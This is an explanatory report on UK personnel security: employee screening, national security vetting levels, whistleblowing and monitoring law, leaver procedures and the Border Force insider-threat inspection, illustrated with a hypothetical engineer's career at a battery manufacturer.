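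Employment history is more revealing. Records from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, can prove that a company paid someone, but not what the person did there or why they left. A former manager could explain both, but many employers confirm only dates and job titles. An applicant can also give a friend's telephone number as the manager's, so it is safer to look up the company's number. Qualifications are easier to check, because even if a forged degree certificate looks perfect, the university will have no record of the student.

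A criminal record certificate covers only offences that led to a conviction or caution, and for most jobs it leaves out the older ones. It is also accurate only on the day of issue. The British bodies that issue these certificates can't see foreign records, so a person who has lived abroad may need a police certificate from each country. NPSA notes that the process varies significantly between countries. A certificate is weak evidence if the government that issued it also sent the applicant. Refugees with nothing to hide may have no safe way to ask the government they fled for a certificate.

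Financial checks can reveal debts and missed payments, which may matter if the job involves handling money. But a greedy person with a good salary can have an excellent credit history.

Many employers also search for applicants online. NPSA offers guidance on this and warns that it presents "a number of challenges". An obvious one is mistaking someone with the same name for the applicant. Another is learning about an applicant's religion or illness, which the employer must then disregard.

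### The Baseline Personnel Security Standard

The UK Government (2024) combines four of these checks in the Baseline Personnel Security Standard (BPSS), which applies to civil servants, the armed forces, temporary staff and government contractors. The Cabinet Office's *Government baseline personnel security standard* still listed version 7.0, published in June 2024, as current in September 2026.

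The four checks cover identity, right to work, employment history for at least the past three years, and unspent criminal convictions (those recent or serious enough that the law still lets employers ask about them), but not finances. The employer makes the checks after the applicant has accepted a provisional offer, and must not use them to shortlist candidates.

Someone who has spent six months or more abroad in the past three years has to supply further evidence, such as proof of residence, foreign references or a police certificate. The organisation should also ask about gaps in employment of six months or more. If it verified identity digitally, it must check that the photograph and personal details match the person who arrives for work.

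Organisations have considerable discretion. If they can't complete a check, they may still hire the person and manage the risk. If someone has previously passed the BPSS, they can let that person start work once they have confirmed identity and right to work, and should then finish any additional checks within three months. The standard also accepts some weaker evidence for convenience. For example, applicants can supply their own HMRC records as a PDF, which would be easier to alter than a record HMRC had sent directly.

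The standard lists warning signs such as undeclared convictions, unsubstantiated qualifications, referees who don't reply and evasive answers. It also says applicants should have a chance to explain any discrepancies. This is sensible, because a missing year on a CV is more often due to illness, childcare or unemployment than to prison.

A common weakness of references is that an employee who is about to be dismissed for fraud can resign first and leave with a clean record. Government departments can check for such cases in the Internal Fraud Hub, a shared database that includes civil servants who would have been dismissed if they had not resigned. Participating organisations bar them for five years.

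A pass has no expiry date. The triggers for a review include a transfer to another organisation, a break in service of more than a year and a reported change in circumstances. A move to a more sensitive job in the same organisation is not a trigger, though NPSA's advice is stricter on this point. This omission matters because the Drinking Water Inspectorate found that water companies did not properly check staff who moved internally into sensitive posts.

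The BPSS is not a security clearance. Any company can copy its four checks, and some private employers have little choice but to do so. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, which regulates the civil nuclear industry, covers the BPSS in its guide for inspectors, *Pre-employment screening and national security vetting* (2025).

### National security vetting

The BPSS tests whether someone is suitable for a job, while national security vetting tests whether they are suitable to hold a clearance. The government classifies its information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Someone who passes the BPSS can access OFFICIAL material and, in exceptional cases, SECRET material under supervision. Some SECRET and TOP SECRET material also carries a codeword, which restricts it to a smaller group.

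The table summarises the levels in UK Government's *National security vetting*, which dates from September 2024.

| Level | Access it allows | What it examines | Longest time before a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accreditation Check (AC) | Secure areas of airports, without an escort | Identity, at least five years' history, unspent convictions, government records | 5 years |
| Counter Terrorist Check (CTC) or Level 1B | Public figures, information or sites that terrorists might target | BPSS, a security questionnaire, the employer's files, spent and unspent convictions, MI5 records | 10 years |
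| Security Check (SC) | Regular access to SECRET; occasional, supervised access to TOP SECRET | As for CTC, plus credit history | 10 years |
| Enhanced Security Check (eSC) | SECRET codeword material, certain IT systems, some overseas posts at risk of espionage | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, an internet questionnaire and an interview | Not given |
| Developed Vetting (DV) | Regular access to TOP SECRET; any TOP SECRET codeword material; the most sensitive nuclear material | As for SC, plus a full review of finances, an interview and interviews with referees | 7 years |
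| Enhanced Developed Vetting (eDV) | A very small number of posts | As for DV, plus a supervisor's interview and questions about family and travel | Not given |

A private employer can't search MI5's records, as government vetters can, and for most jobs it can't see spent convictions. Applicants for Security Check (SC) clearance are interviewed only in exceptional cases, if concerns remain or MI5 recommends it. For Developed Vetting (DV), a trained investigator interviews both the applicant and people who know them. The financial review covers assets, debts, income and spending, including joint finances with a spouse or partner.

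An SC clearance can go up to ten years without a review, or up to seven for contractors whose companies do not hold a clearance for their own sites. The organisation that owns the risk can set a shorter period.

### Who can sponsor a clearance

Individuals and ordinary companies cannot apply for vetting themselves. The department responsible for a post decides whether it needs a clearance and at what level. According to the Cabinet Office's *Obtaining personal information held by UKSV* (2020), vetting begins when a sponsor identifies a post or contract that requires it. UK Security Vetting (UKSV), the government's main vetting provider, then carries out the checks.

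A company can get SC clearance for its staff only if some of its work requires access to classified or otherwise protected government assets. A drug company without such work can't get it for its scientists, even if they have developed a vaccine that a foreign state wants to copy, while a company with ten engineers on a minor defence contract may be able to get it for them.

This restriction makes sense because vetting is intrusive, it uses records that the law otherwise keeps from employers, and UKSV has struggled with its existing workload. Civil Service World's *Cabinet Office scraps 'ambitious and expensive' vetting transformation programme* describes a National Audit Office report that found delays were hampering the work of government. The Cabinet Office later scrapped a large vetting reform programme that UKSV's customers couldn't afford. They preferred smaller improvements.

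Industry Personnel Security Assurance (IPSA) allows approved companies to sponsor clearances themselves. The Industry Security Assurance Centre, part of the Ministry of Defence's security system, runs the scheme and began introducing it in late 2021. The launch rules, in Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Accreditation and Ongoing Assurance Guide*, require a company to:

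- have a legitimate need to supply vetted staff for government contracts
- have a contract with the Ministry of Defence, its supply chain or an international equivalent
- be registered at Companies House and run its vetting from the UK
- have at least 20 vetted people, or expect to within three years
- have at least one director who is British and lives in the UK.

The minimum of 20 does not apply to companies that hold a Facility Security Clearance, which lets them keep classified material on their own sites. These companies have to go through IPSA whatever their size. An approved company may sponsor people in its supply chain, so a smaller company can use a larger one as its sponsor. The engineers in Leeds would probably get their clearances this way.

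IPSA allows a company to sponsor people for vetting but doesn't give it a general right to have its staff vetted. The Industry Security Assurance Centre's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance Personnel Reliability Framework* requires each person to have passed the BPSS and have a clear need for classified material before the company sponsors them. The company also has continuing duties towards its vetted staff. It can't advertise its IPSA status, so customers can't use the scheme as a public mark of good security.

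### The Mandelson case

Vetting became a political issue in 2026 because of Peter Mandelson, whom the government had appointed ambassador to Washington and later sacked. He had failed developed vetting, according to the headline of RUSI's *What is developed vetting?* (2026). UKSV makes a recommendation, but the department remains accountable for the appointment and for managing the risk, as a minister confirmed in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Appointments* (2026).

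The government suspended the Foreign Office's right to overrule UKSV on 17 April, according to Beyond the Vote (2026), a website that summarises parliamentary papers. Candidates for politically appointed diplomatic posts must now pass vetting before the government announces their names. Three days later the prime minister, Keir Starmer, told the Commons that he had asked for a review of the whole process, which would consider whether a department should ever be able to depart from UKSV's recommendation (Parallel Parliament, *Security Vetting*, 2026).

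Sir Adrian Fulford is leading that review. In June the government expected it to take about two months, but its findings were still unpublished on 26 November. Emily Thornberry, who chairs the Foreign Affairs Committee, called the delay "a real barrier to progress" in the committee's *Dame Emily Thornberry comments on Mandelson papers* (2026). The rules on overruling UKSV may change again once the review is finished. The only notable change in 2025 was much smaller. UK Security Vetting (2020) added a code of conduct for applicants to its guidance that October.

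None of this has made it easier for a private company to obtain clearances. The case does offer employers that make their own checks a reason to decide in advance who can overrule a bad result, because a manager who has already announced a star recruit is badly placed to judge whether a false reference matters.

### What the law allows

Data protection law requires an employer to have a lawful reason for each check, to collect no more than it needs and to tell applicants how it will use the information. Consent is rarely a good reason, because applicants can't freely refuse. Under the BPSS, for example, anyone who refuses the checks loses the offer. An employer also generally commits a criminal offence if it makes applicants use data protection law to request their own police records and hand them over.

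The Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974 limits questions about convictions. After a set period without reoffending, a conviction becomes "spent", and for most jobs the employer must treat the person as if the offence had never happened. In England and Wales, an 18-month prison sentence for fraud normally becomes spent four years after the sentence ends. An applicant for an ordinary office job can then lawfully say they have no convictions. The Act makes exceptions for some work, including jobs involving national security or law enforcement. Scotland and Northern Ireland have different periods.

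Even an unspent conviction should not rule someone out automatically. Under the BPSS, organisations should consider how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, whether it was part of a pattern and whether it is relevant to the job. For example, a fraud conviction is more relevant to a job in a finance department than to one in a kitchen.

Of the legal limits on hiring checks, employers worried about foreign spies are most likely to break equality law. The Equality Act 2010 treats nationality and national origin as part of race, so a company that rejects every Russian or Chinese applicant is almost always discriminating unlawfully. The Act allows proportionate action to safeguard national security, but a company would have to show that its action met that test, and general unease about a country is unlikely to be enough. The Civil Service can reserve certain posts for particular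 nationalities under its own rules, which don't apply to other employers.

Indirect discrimination is easier to commit by accident. A requirement for five years' UK residence applies to everybody but excludes far more foreigners than Britons, so the employer must be able to justify it. Under the BPSS, a lack of UK residence may not be an automatic bar. These rules matter most to employers with international workforces, including AI companies.

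To protect itself, a company can still ask every applicant for a sensitive research post about outside funding, second jobs and conflicts of interest, and check all the answers in the same way. This is fairer than singling out certain nationalities, and it is better security because a foreign state can also recruit a British citizen. In its quick guide, NPSA similarly asks employers to make sure their checks are proportionate, consistent, legal and accurate.

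### How much can screening achieve?

Only 7 of the 120 cases in CPNI's study (about 6%) involved infiltrators, though the study probably missed some who were never caught. Even a perfect test for hostile intent at the interview would not have prevented the other 113 cases, because those people had apparently not yet decided to do anything wrong.

However, the study could count only infiltrators who got in. If 28 infiltrators had applied and screening had turned away 21, it would have stopped three-quarters of them, and the study would still have found 7. The figures of 28 and 21 are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

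Deterrence is even harder to measure, because people who decide not to apply leave no record. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) explicitly excluded the question of whether vetting deters malign people or keeps them out. A thief with a forged reference would plausibly avoid an employer known to telephone referees, but a foreign intelligence service is more likely to prepare a better story or approach somebody who already works there. Either might also try to get in through a cleaning contractor with weaker checks, which is why NPSA wants the same checks throughout the supply chain.

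The best argument for screening is that it can show whether any applicant, not just an infiltrator, has lied or hidden something important. CPNI described it as partly "a test of character" for this reason. If one in ten of the 113 insiders in the study who were not infiltrators had told a lie that a basic check would have exposed, screening could have kept out 11 of them, which is more than the total number of infiltrators. The one in ten is a guess. To test this, researchers would need to compare how often insiders and honest colleagues had lied in their applications, and no British figures on this appear to be public.

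An employer can reject somebody who has invented a medical degree without needing those figures, because the lie is reason enough, whether or not the person would ever have become a threat. Vulnerabilities such as debt are different, because most people in debt will never harm their employer. If a check shows that a new payroll clerk is struggling with debt, the company can offer help and require a second person to approve payments.

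Even the most thorough vetting can clear someone who later misuses their access. Daniel Houghton, who copied top secret files at MI6, had almost certainly passed developed vetting to get access to them.

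## What does the guidance ask for between the first day and the last?

Once someone has started work, NPSA relies on good management as much as on monitoring. It asks employers to train staff, limit the access that comes with each job, notice when people are struggling, give staff a safe way to raise concerns, and close all of a person's accounts when they leave. UK law restricts monitoring more than any of the other measures, and monitoring works badly where people share passwords.

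Most of the detail comes from the 2014 guide, *Ongoing Personnel Security*. NPSA's insider risk page, last updated in April 2025, lists ongoing personnel security among its current guidance. The management advice is still sound, but the legal appendix cites the Data Protection Act 1998, which Parliament has since replaced.

To see how the measures fit together, suppose an engineer called Moira joins a battery manufacturer with 400 staff to test finished battery packs.

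### Induction and training

New staff form their view of security during induction, according to NPSA's *Ongoing Personnel Security guidance*, a web page that also links to material for a new joiner's first 12 months. The 2014 guide recommends explaining the reasons for the rules at induction and giving particular groups refresher training later. It also suggests teaching staff skills they can use at home, such as how to bank safely online, because they then tend to take the workplace rules more seriously.

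Training is meant to correct the lax habits that CPNI found in its insider cases, such as leaving sensitive papers on desks. It also prepares staff for strangers who try to manipulate them. NPSA recommends extra practice for IT administrators, security guards and people who deal with customers, so that they can end a suspicious conversation and know that their managers will support them.

In her first week, Moira learns whom to call if a stranger asks about test results. Such training mainly takes staff time. A one-hour refresher each year for 400 people takes 400 working hours, about a quarter of one full-time job.

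### Access that matches the job

Moira can open the test results but not the chemical recipes for the battery cells, because she doesn't need the recipes. NPSA calls this role-based access. It wants employers to review access regularly and let access expire at the end of a posting. Anyone who wants an extension should have to apply again in the same way.

Broad access makes leaks more likely and harder to trace. NCSC describes the leak of a draft policy from a government department. Shared mailboxes had given up to 180 people access to it within a very short time, and investigators had to consider all of them.

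Limiting access can't prevent misuse by someone who needs the information for their job. In 2014 a disgruntled employee of a large supermarket copied the salary details of thousands of colleagues onto a memory stick and published them. He was allowed to see the data, and the company had no controls on copying it. Responding to the incident cost £2.26 million.

Strict access controls also slow people down. If Moira has to wait three days for permission to open a file, a colleague will probably email it to her.

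### Managers who notice and act

In Moira's second year the company promotes somebody else to a post she wanted. She becomes curt and starts missing meetings.

NPSA expects her line manager to notice and to talk to her informally before the problem grows. This addresses one of the main failings in CPNI's study, where managers had left problems at work unresolved. The 2014 guide acknowledges that managers often do nothing by default. It recommends that employers train managers for these conversations, write security duties into their job descriptions, and discipline those who neglect them. The threat of discipline could backfire, because a manager who fears punishment for missing something may report every bad mood.

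The guide also says that managers must base their concerns on evidence from the workplace. They may ask about an employee's private life when work is suffering or the employee has clearly broken a policy, but the questions should centre on conduct at work. Employers should have objective checks that protect staff from a manager with a grudge.

For sensitive jobs, NPSA suggests an annual security form that covers changes in finances and personal circumstances. An employer that foreign states might target could also ask for a list of contacts with foreign nationals. It should ask everyone in the role, as with checks before hiring.

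Managers see less of people who work from home, so NPSA advises agreeing in advance how often to meet and by what means.

Moira's manager learns that nobody explained the promotion decision to her and helps her file a formal grievance. NPSA lists a poor grievance process among the things that make an organisation vulnerable, because discontent can turn into disaffection.

### A safe way to report concerns

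Employees usually report a worry about a colleague to their line manager first. When that isn't enough, NPSA suggests a hotline, which can be a telephone number, a web page or an email address. It should be open 24 hours a day, because people are less likely to call while sitting near the person they want to report. If the company runs the hotline itself, the department that investigates reports should not operate it.

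NPSA has often found that staff who saw unusual behaviour said nothing, a problem that hotlines are meant to address. Its campaign *It's OK to Say* encourages staff to speak up. NPSA advises explaining the threat before showing the campaign's animation, because staff could otherwise easily take it as an invitation to inform on each other.

The 2014 guide allows employers to use the same hotline for welfare calls, such as those about money trouble. This saves money, but an employee in debt might not call a number that also takes reports of suspicious behaviour. The guide says an employer can't always keep a caller anonymous, particularly if a case leads to a prosecution. It also recommends sanctions for malicious reports.

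### When is a disclosure whistleblowing?

While Moira waits for a decision on her grievance, she finds records suggesting that a supervisor approved battery packs that had failed a fire test. She is now an angry employee with information that could damage the company. If she discloses it properly, the law in Great Britain protects her.

A disclosure qualifies under the Employment Rights Act 1996 only if the worker reasonably believes that it is in the public interest and tends to show a listed type of wrongdoing. The list covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, danger to health or safety, environmental damage and the deliberate concealment of any of these. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment. Failed fire tests would probably count as a danger to safety. Moira's complaint about her promotion probably wouldn't qualify, because it mainly concerns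 her.

She doesn't have to be right, provided her belief is reasonable. Her anger doesn't disqualify her either, because in 2013 Parliament removed the requirement to act in good faith.

Protection also depends on whom she tells. The table follows the government's *Whistleblowing guidance for employers*, published in April 2026, and the 1996 Act.

| What Moira does | Does the law protect her? |
|---|---|
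| Tells the company about the fire tests | Yes |
| Tells a lawyer while getting legal advice | Yes |
| Tells a regulator on the official list | Yes, if she reasonably believes that the matter is within its remit and that what she says is substantially true |
| Tells a newspaper | Only in limited circumstances |
| Gives a competitor the cell recipes | No, because they don't show any wrongdoing |
| Commits an offence by making the disclosure | No |

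The official list, *Whistleblowing*, matches regulators to subjects and says that workers can also go to their MP. Moira is protected when she talks to a newspaper only if she reasonably believes that the information is substantially true, is not acting for personal gain, and is acting reasonably. One further condition must apply, such as that she has already told the company or a regulator, or that the failure is exceptionally serious.

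The last row matters most to people who handle official secrets, since revealing them can be a crime even when they show wrongdoing.

If the company dismisses Moira for making a protected disclosure, an employment tribunal can award her uncapped compensation. A confidentiality agreement can't prevent her from making such a disclosure. However, the company has no legal duty to act on what she reports or to have a whistleblowing policy.

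The law leaves out some people whom NPSA counts as insiders. Most self-employed contractors are unlikely to have this protection, as are the staff of MI5, MI6 and GCHQ.

NPSA's definitions don't separate whistleblowers from leakers. If the company loses a contract because of Moira's report, then on a strict reading the report is an insider event, because it is activity by an insider that has resulted in loss. The 2014 guide explains whistleblowing law accurately for its date, but it also lists "dissent" and "ethical concerns" among the circumstances that can make an employee vulnerable. An employer that put Moira under extra monitoring because of her report could be treating her unfairly in the legal sense. It would be safer to have someone outside the insider risk team assess the report first.

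### Contractors

An agency technician works beside Moira in the test laboratory. The agency hired and screened him, but the company bears the risk of giving him access. NPSA wants contractors to have the same checks as permanent staff in similar jobs. It also wants the company to confirm that the person who arrives is the one the agency screened, for example by comparing photographs.

The contract should let the company audit the agency's security and approve any subcontractor. It should also require the agency to report if it dismisses the technician or learns of his arrest. His pass should look different from a permanent one and expire each day.

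These measures address a common failing, in which a company takes someone on for a few weeks, then keeps renewing the contract without screening them again. They add to the price and can delay urgent work. If the company can't wait for the check results, NPSA suggests escorting the contractor or restricting their hours.

The 2014 guide also warns that contractors may have irregular income and weaker loyalty. This is hard to reconcile with CPNI's 2013 advice not to assume that contractors are more likely to leak.

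### Which records does protective monitoring combine?

NPSA wants employers to combine records from three departments. Personnel has records of performance and welfare, IT has logs of who opened which files, and security has records of passes, door access and broken rules.

Most computer systems can record each event, including failed attempts to open a file, with a username, date and time. The employer decides which patterns should raise an alert, and someone who knows what normal work looks like reviews each alert. The reviewer may have to compare logs from the database, the firewall and the email system to detect somebody removing data.

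NPSA wants one accountable owner for all this, partly because departments hadn't shared what they knew in some of the cases CPNI studied. It also wants someone to be accountable for keeping the monitoring legal and proportionate. The owner and their team will know a great deal about everyone, so the company needs to limit and record their access too. NCSC warns that logs must be protected from tampering, because malicious insiders can include long-serving staff who know the systems well.

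At Moira's company, the personnel department knows about her grievance, IT sees that she has copied 60 test files, and the door records show that she came in on a Saturday. These facts look much worse together than separately, but she was collecting the fire test records for her report. The company has good reason to ask her about the combined record, which is a poor basis for an accusation.

NCSC advises employers to prevent risky actions when they can do so without disrupting the business, to monitor the ones they can't prevent, and to keep records they can audit later of the ones they can't monitor. For example, a pop-up that warns Moira she is about to email someone outside the company would prevent many mistakes without anybody reading her email.

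### What does the law require?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforces data protection law. Its *Employment practices and data protection* marks legal duties with "must" and good practice with "should". An employer can depart from a "should" if it can show that its own approach also complies with the law.

ICO's *Data protection and monitoring workers* sets out these main duties:

- **Lawful basis.** The employer must have a recognised legal reason for the monitoring. As with checks before hiring, consent is rarely valid.
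- **Purpose.** It must record why it is monitoring, and can't collect information just in case it proves useful.
- **Impact assessment.** It must assess the risks to workers before any monitoring that is likely to be high risk. If it can't reduce a high risk, it must consult the ICO before starting.
- **Openness.** It must tell workers what it collects and why, except in very rare cases.
- **Limits.** It must collect no more than it needs, keep it no longer than necessary, and usually give workers a copy of their own information if they ask.

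The employer should also consult workers or their union during planning. It should give overall responsibility to the most senior level of management, which fits well with NPSA's call for a single owner.

Employers most often rely on "legitimate interests" as their lawful basis for monitoring workers. They must show that they have a genuine purpose, that monitoring is necessary for it, and that workers' rights don't outweigh it. Workers can object, and the employer then needs compelling reasons to continue.

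The ICO's page lists six lawful bases, but a seventh, "recognised legitimate interest", came into force on 5 February 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026). It covers a short list of purposes, including preventing crime, and doesn't require the employer to weigh its interests against the worker's, so it could help a company investigating a theft. But Chambers, in *Key provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2026), expects the changes to have little practical effect on the test employers already apply, so a company would be unwise to rely on the new basis for routine monitoring.

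The rules are stricter for some monitoring methods. An employer must carry out an impact assessment before it monitors emails or messages, according to ICO's *Specific data protection considerations for different ways or methods of monitoring workers*, which is under review because of the 2025 Act. Reading their content is hard to justify if records of who wrote to whom would be enough. In one ICO example, a recruitment agency suspects staff of passing secrets to a competitor, so it uses itemised call records to narrow down who might be responsible before it monitors anyone more closely. Workers can expect more privacy at home than in the office, and an employer is particularly unlikely to be able to justify taking pictures of them through their webcams.

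A written policy can't remove every expectation of privacy at work, according to a summary of the law published by NPSA. The ICO says an employer that bans personal calls but tolerates a few can't use the ban to justify monitoring them.

Secret monitoring is lawful only in exceptional circumstances. Senior managers should authorise it, and only if they have grounds to suspect a crime or gross misconduct and to think that telling staff would hamper the investigation. They must carry out an impact assessment, and they should target the monitoring narrowly and stop it when the investigation ends.

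Data protection law complicates NPSA's combined record. If the company collected door records for security, it generally can't reuse them to judge Moira's timekeeping. Notes about her health or union membership have extra protection, so the company must meet a further legal condition to use them. Even if it already holds the records, the company has to decide in advance which ones it may combine and for what purpose, and then tell staff.

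Software that learns each employee's habits and flags unusual behaviour increases the risk. DLA Piper's *The Threat* (2025) warns of "scope creep", where a company buys such a tool for security and then uses its data to evaluate staff. Monitoring also reduces goodwill. In research that ICO (2023) published with its guidance, 70% of the public said they would find monitoring by an employer intrusive.

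### Why culture counts as a measure

NPSA's framework lists security culture separately from training and monitoring because the other measures depend on it. A log shows which account opened a file, but if Moira and the technician share a login, the account holder may not be the person who opened it. According to the 2014 guide, monitoring produces useful results only where staff are unlikely to share passes and passwords. A hotline is also of little use if nobody trusts the people who answer it.

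Too much security can damage the culture it relies on. NCSC gives the example of an employee who has to enter five long passwords and keeps them on a note under the keyboard. It says most insider breaches are like this and come from staff trying to do jobs that restrictive security has made harder, though it gives no figures. It criticises arbitrary rules about password complexity, while the 2014 guide advises employers to make staff change passwords regularly.

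NCSC advises employers to ask what staff will do instead before blocking something. If the battery company bans memory sticks when its test equipment has no other way to export data, engineers may well start photographing the screen with their own phones, which is worse. When monitoring detects a workaround, NCSC recommends telling the employee what the company has noticed and asking what problem they are trying to solve.

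Culture changes slowly. NPSA offers a staff survey to measure it and tells senior managers to follow the rules themselves. NCSC makes a similar point about monitoring, citing David Petraeus, the CIA director who shared classified documents with his biographer. Senior people often have access to the most critical assets, so they should not be exempt.

### Moving to a more sensitive job

The company upholds Moira's grievance and offers her a post in cell design, where she will use the recipes. She could now do more harm, so NPSA advises screening her again. The Drinking Water Inspectorate found that water companies were neglecting this step. The company should also cancel any access that the new job doesn't require.

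A second check costs little, but it can feel like an accusation, especially to somebody who has just reported her supervisor. The company should apply the same check to everybody who moves into cell design. If it introduced the check only for Moira, she could argue that it was punishing her for her disclosure.

She passes the check and gets her new access. Nobody cancels the old one.

### From notice to the last day

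A year later, on 1 March, Moira accepts a job with a competitor and gives three months' notice. NPSA's *Exit procedures guidance* (2023) asks her manager to assess the risk as soon as he hears. He should consider why she is leaving, where she is going and what she has access to, and consult the security and personnel departments if he needs to.

The company can leave Moira's access unchanged, reduce it, or ask her to go at once. NPSA warns that unnecessary restrictions may create the resentment they are meant to guard against. Since she is joining a competitor, the company stops her from opening new recipes but lets her keep the files she needs for her handover.

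The guidance also recommends looking back over the 30 days before the company learned that the employee was leaving, if the risk justifies it. Somebody who plans to take information may copy it before resigning, because they expect closer monitoring afterwards. NCSC suggests extra monitoring during an employee's last 30 days, from the day they give notice, or both. For Moira, NPSA's 30 days are roughly February and NCSC's last 30 days are in May, so a company that checked only May would miss anything she copied before she resigned.

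Such checks are hard to reconcile with NCSC's further advice that monitoring should not be "individually targeted". An employer can largely avoid the conflict by applying the same review to everyone who resigns from a role with similar access, and telling staff about it beforehand.

An exit interview normally takes place in the final week, or at the start of the notice period if the risk is high. The employee may speak more freely if their line manager isn't there. NPSA wants the interviewer to ask why the person is leaving and what they think of the company's security, and to assure them that honest answers won't lead to a bad reference.

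Checklists cover the rest. The employee returns passes, keys, laptops, telephones and papers, and the company asks the employee's previous departments whether anything is missing. It then blocks the employee's accounts and passes, changes shared passwords and door codes, and cancels their company credit card and authority to sign. Nobody should sign off the checklist until every item is complete. In Moira's case, the company finally discovers through the checklist that she can still open everything in the test laboratory.

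For people who can't return to the site, such as those on long-term sick leave, NPSA suggests a video interview or a questionnaire, with equipment sent back by recorded post.

### An investigation

The February review shows that Moira copied 350 design files to a memory stick ten days before she resigned. The company has to act quickly because she could leave with the files.

NPSA's 2014 guide says that an investigator's main duty is to establish the facts and be fair to everyone involved. The supervisor Moira reported must have no part in the inquiry. Only people who need to know should hear about it. The investigator should record each step and the reason for it. The company should agree with its lawyers and the personnel department whether to suspend her or reduce her access. It should contact the police early if it suspects a crime.

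The interviewer should gather information without hostility, and Moira should have the chance to bring a colleague or union representative. She says she copied the files for the engineer taking over her work. He confirms this and produces the stick from a locked drawer, and the log shows that nobody has opened it on any other computer. The company takes no action against her.

These rules are meant to stop employers overreacting to accusations, which can lead to expensive tribunal cases and a disaffected workforce. Acting too slowly is also a danger. If Moira had sent the files to the competitor, NPSA's options would have included removing her at once, calling the police and informing her new employer. The company should take legal advice before contacting the new employer, since Moira could lose the job over a mistaken allegation.

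NPSA also wants employers to look for the root cause of an insider act and revisit their risk assessment. Moira did nothing wrong, but the company has learned that it has no proper way to hand over files and that it doesn't cancel old access.

### After she leaves

Moira still has some duties to the company after her last day. At the exit interview, the company should remind her of her obligations about confidential information and intellectual property, and of the Official Secrets Act if it applies. Some organisations ask leavers to sign a summary of these obligations. The summary must not imply that she has to keep quiet about the fire tests, because whistleblowing protection continues after a job ends. NPSA also suggests advising leavers on what to say about their old job on professional networking sites.

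The company's own task is to make sure her access has really ended. In 2013 an American airport company lost its contract after failing to collect or deactivate the passes of more than 20 former employees. One of them got into restricted areas at least twice with a colleague's help.

Cancelling a leaver's pass may not keep them out of the employer's systems. In January of the same year, a manager who had left a communications company through redundancy told his former colleagues that he was back as a contractor and waiting for a new pass and laptop. One of them used their own login to let him into the company's systems. NPSA advises telling security guards about a leaver's future access, and this case suggests that employers should tell the leaver's old team as well.

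## Is there evidence that the UK approach works?

The public evidence is much better on whether organisations follow NPSA's advice than on whether following it prevents harm. NPSA's scoring system rates what employers do. Inspectors and testers have found serious gaps at Border Force and in financial firms, and a few experiments have measured whether staff report suspicious approaches. Paul Martin, who once ran NPSA's predecessor, thinks much of personnel security still depends on custom.

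### How NPSA scores an organisation

The Personnel Security Maturity Model has seven elements: governance and leadership, insider risk assessment, pre-employment screening, ongoing personnel security, monitoring, investigation and discipline, and security culture. NPSA assesses them against six levels.

| Level | Typical behaviour | Risk, according to NPSA |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Innocent | No formal policies or training; senior managers are unconcerned | Very high |
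| 1: Aware | Does what employment law or regulation requires; nobody on the board is responsible | High |
| 2: Developing | Uses standard templates; counts breaches and alarms | Medium high |
| 3: Competent | Has a consistent approach; managers accept that their own decisions can cause problems | Medium |
| 4: Effective | Looks for early signs as well as past incidents; most staff accept some responsibility | Medium low |
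| 5: Excellent | A board member has overall responsibility; all staff accept some | Low |

The risk ratings in the last column are part of NPSA's definitions of the levels, not measurements. NPSA gives no figures to show that "Excellent" organisations suffer fewer insider events than "Aware" ones. Another mark of an "Innocent" organisation is that its managers have not tried to contact NPSA, which is a poor guide to how well they run it.

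Within each element, NPSA looks for evidence of existence, implementation, consistency and effectiveness. For a leavers' procedure, an assessor might ask whether the company has written one, whether managers use it, whether it covers contractors and directors alike, and whether leavers' accounts are actually closed. In its own sample question on effectiveness, NPSA asks only how the organisation reviews its policies, for instance after an incident. A company could answer that well without knowing whether the policies had ever stopped anyone.

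The main evidence is a questionnaire that organisations fill in about themselves. An NPSA adviser may ask for more information, and NPSA checks that its assessments are consistent with one another. NPSA then compares the result with the level the organisation wants to reach, which a regulator or government department may have set. An organisation with a target to meet has a reason to overrate itself, and the Drinking Water Inspectorate found that water companies did so when they rated their own security.

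Giving organisations credit just for having a policy is also risky. In CREST's recorded discussion, Ros Searle, a psychologist at the University of Glasgow, described research in which organisations with codes of conduct showed more "moral disengagement", meaning that people found ways to see bad behaviour as acceptable. Informal ways of reporting problems seemed to work better. The codes may not have caused the disengagement, since an organisation with a bad record has more reason to write a code. But Martin agreed that many organisations have a policy instead of taking much action.

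The model is still a sensible way to find gaps. A company that answers honestly may notice that it has never screened its contractors, and it can fix that whatever its score.

### The Border Force inspection

Border Force, the part of the Home Office that runs passport and customs controls, has been examined more thoroughly. Its officers have access to vulnerable people, valuable goods and seized drugs. In 2018 a court sentenced one of them, Simon Pellett, to 23 years in prison for firearms and drug offences in which he used an official vehicle. Border Force launched an insider threat programme the same year.

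*An inspection of Border Force insider threat* (Neal, 2023) compared that programme with NPSA's guidance, theme by theme. Between January and March 2023, inspectors working for David Neal, then the independent chief inspector of borders and immigration, read internal documents, analysed a staff survey, watched operations at Dover and took NPSA's online course. They also interviewed Border Force and Home Office staff of most ranks, other law enforcement agencies and a trade union. The inspection did not cover contractors or physical security. It used NPSA's old definition of an insider, because NPSA changed the definition only the day before Neal sent his report to the home secretary.

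The inspectors approved of some of Border Force's measures. It had set up a team to help staff who were vulnerable to corruption, and had added its own checks on recruits to the standard government ones. Between September 2020 and January 2023, 581 applicants failed those extra checks. This is the closest figure in the inspection to a count of harm prevented, but it doesn't show what the checks achieved. Border Force would also need to know how many of the 581 were harmless, and how many of the people who passed later misused their access.

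The worst problem was that nobody had all the relevant information, as staff in both Border Force and the Home Office admitted. The insider threat team had no access to personnel records, and the anti-corruption intelligence unit struggled to find out basic facts about where an officer worked. Border Force commissioned an analyst to look for patterns but had trouble sharing the data. CPNI had found the same failure in its insider cases ten years earlier.

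Authority was also unclear. Staff named the Director General of Border Force as the owner of insider risk, but the Home Office controlled personnel policy. Border Force had wanted to test staff for drugs and alcohol since 2018 and still hadn't started. In its paper making the case, it gave little evidence and argued mainly that the public could reasonably expect such tests of a law enforcement body. Trade unions did not support random testing, and there was a risk of legal challenge.

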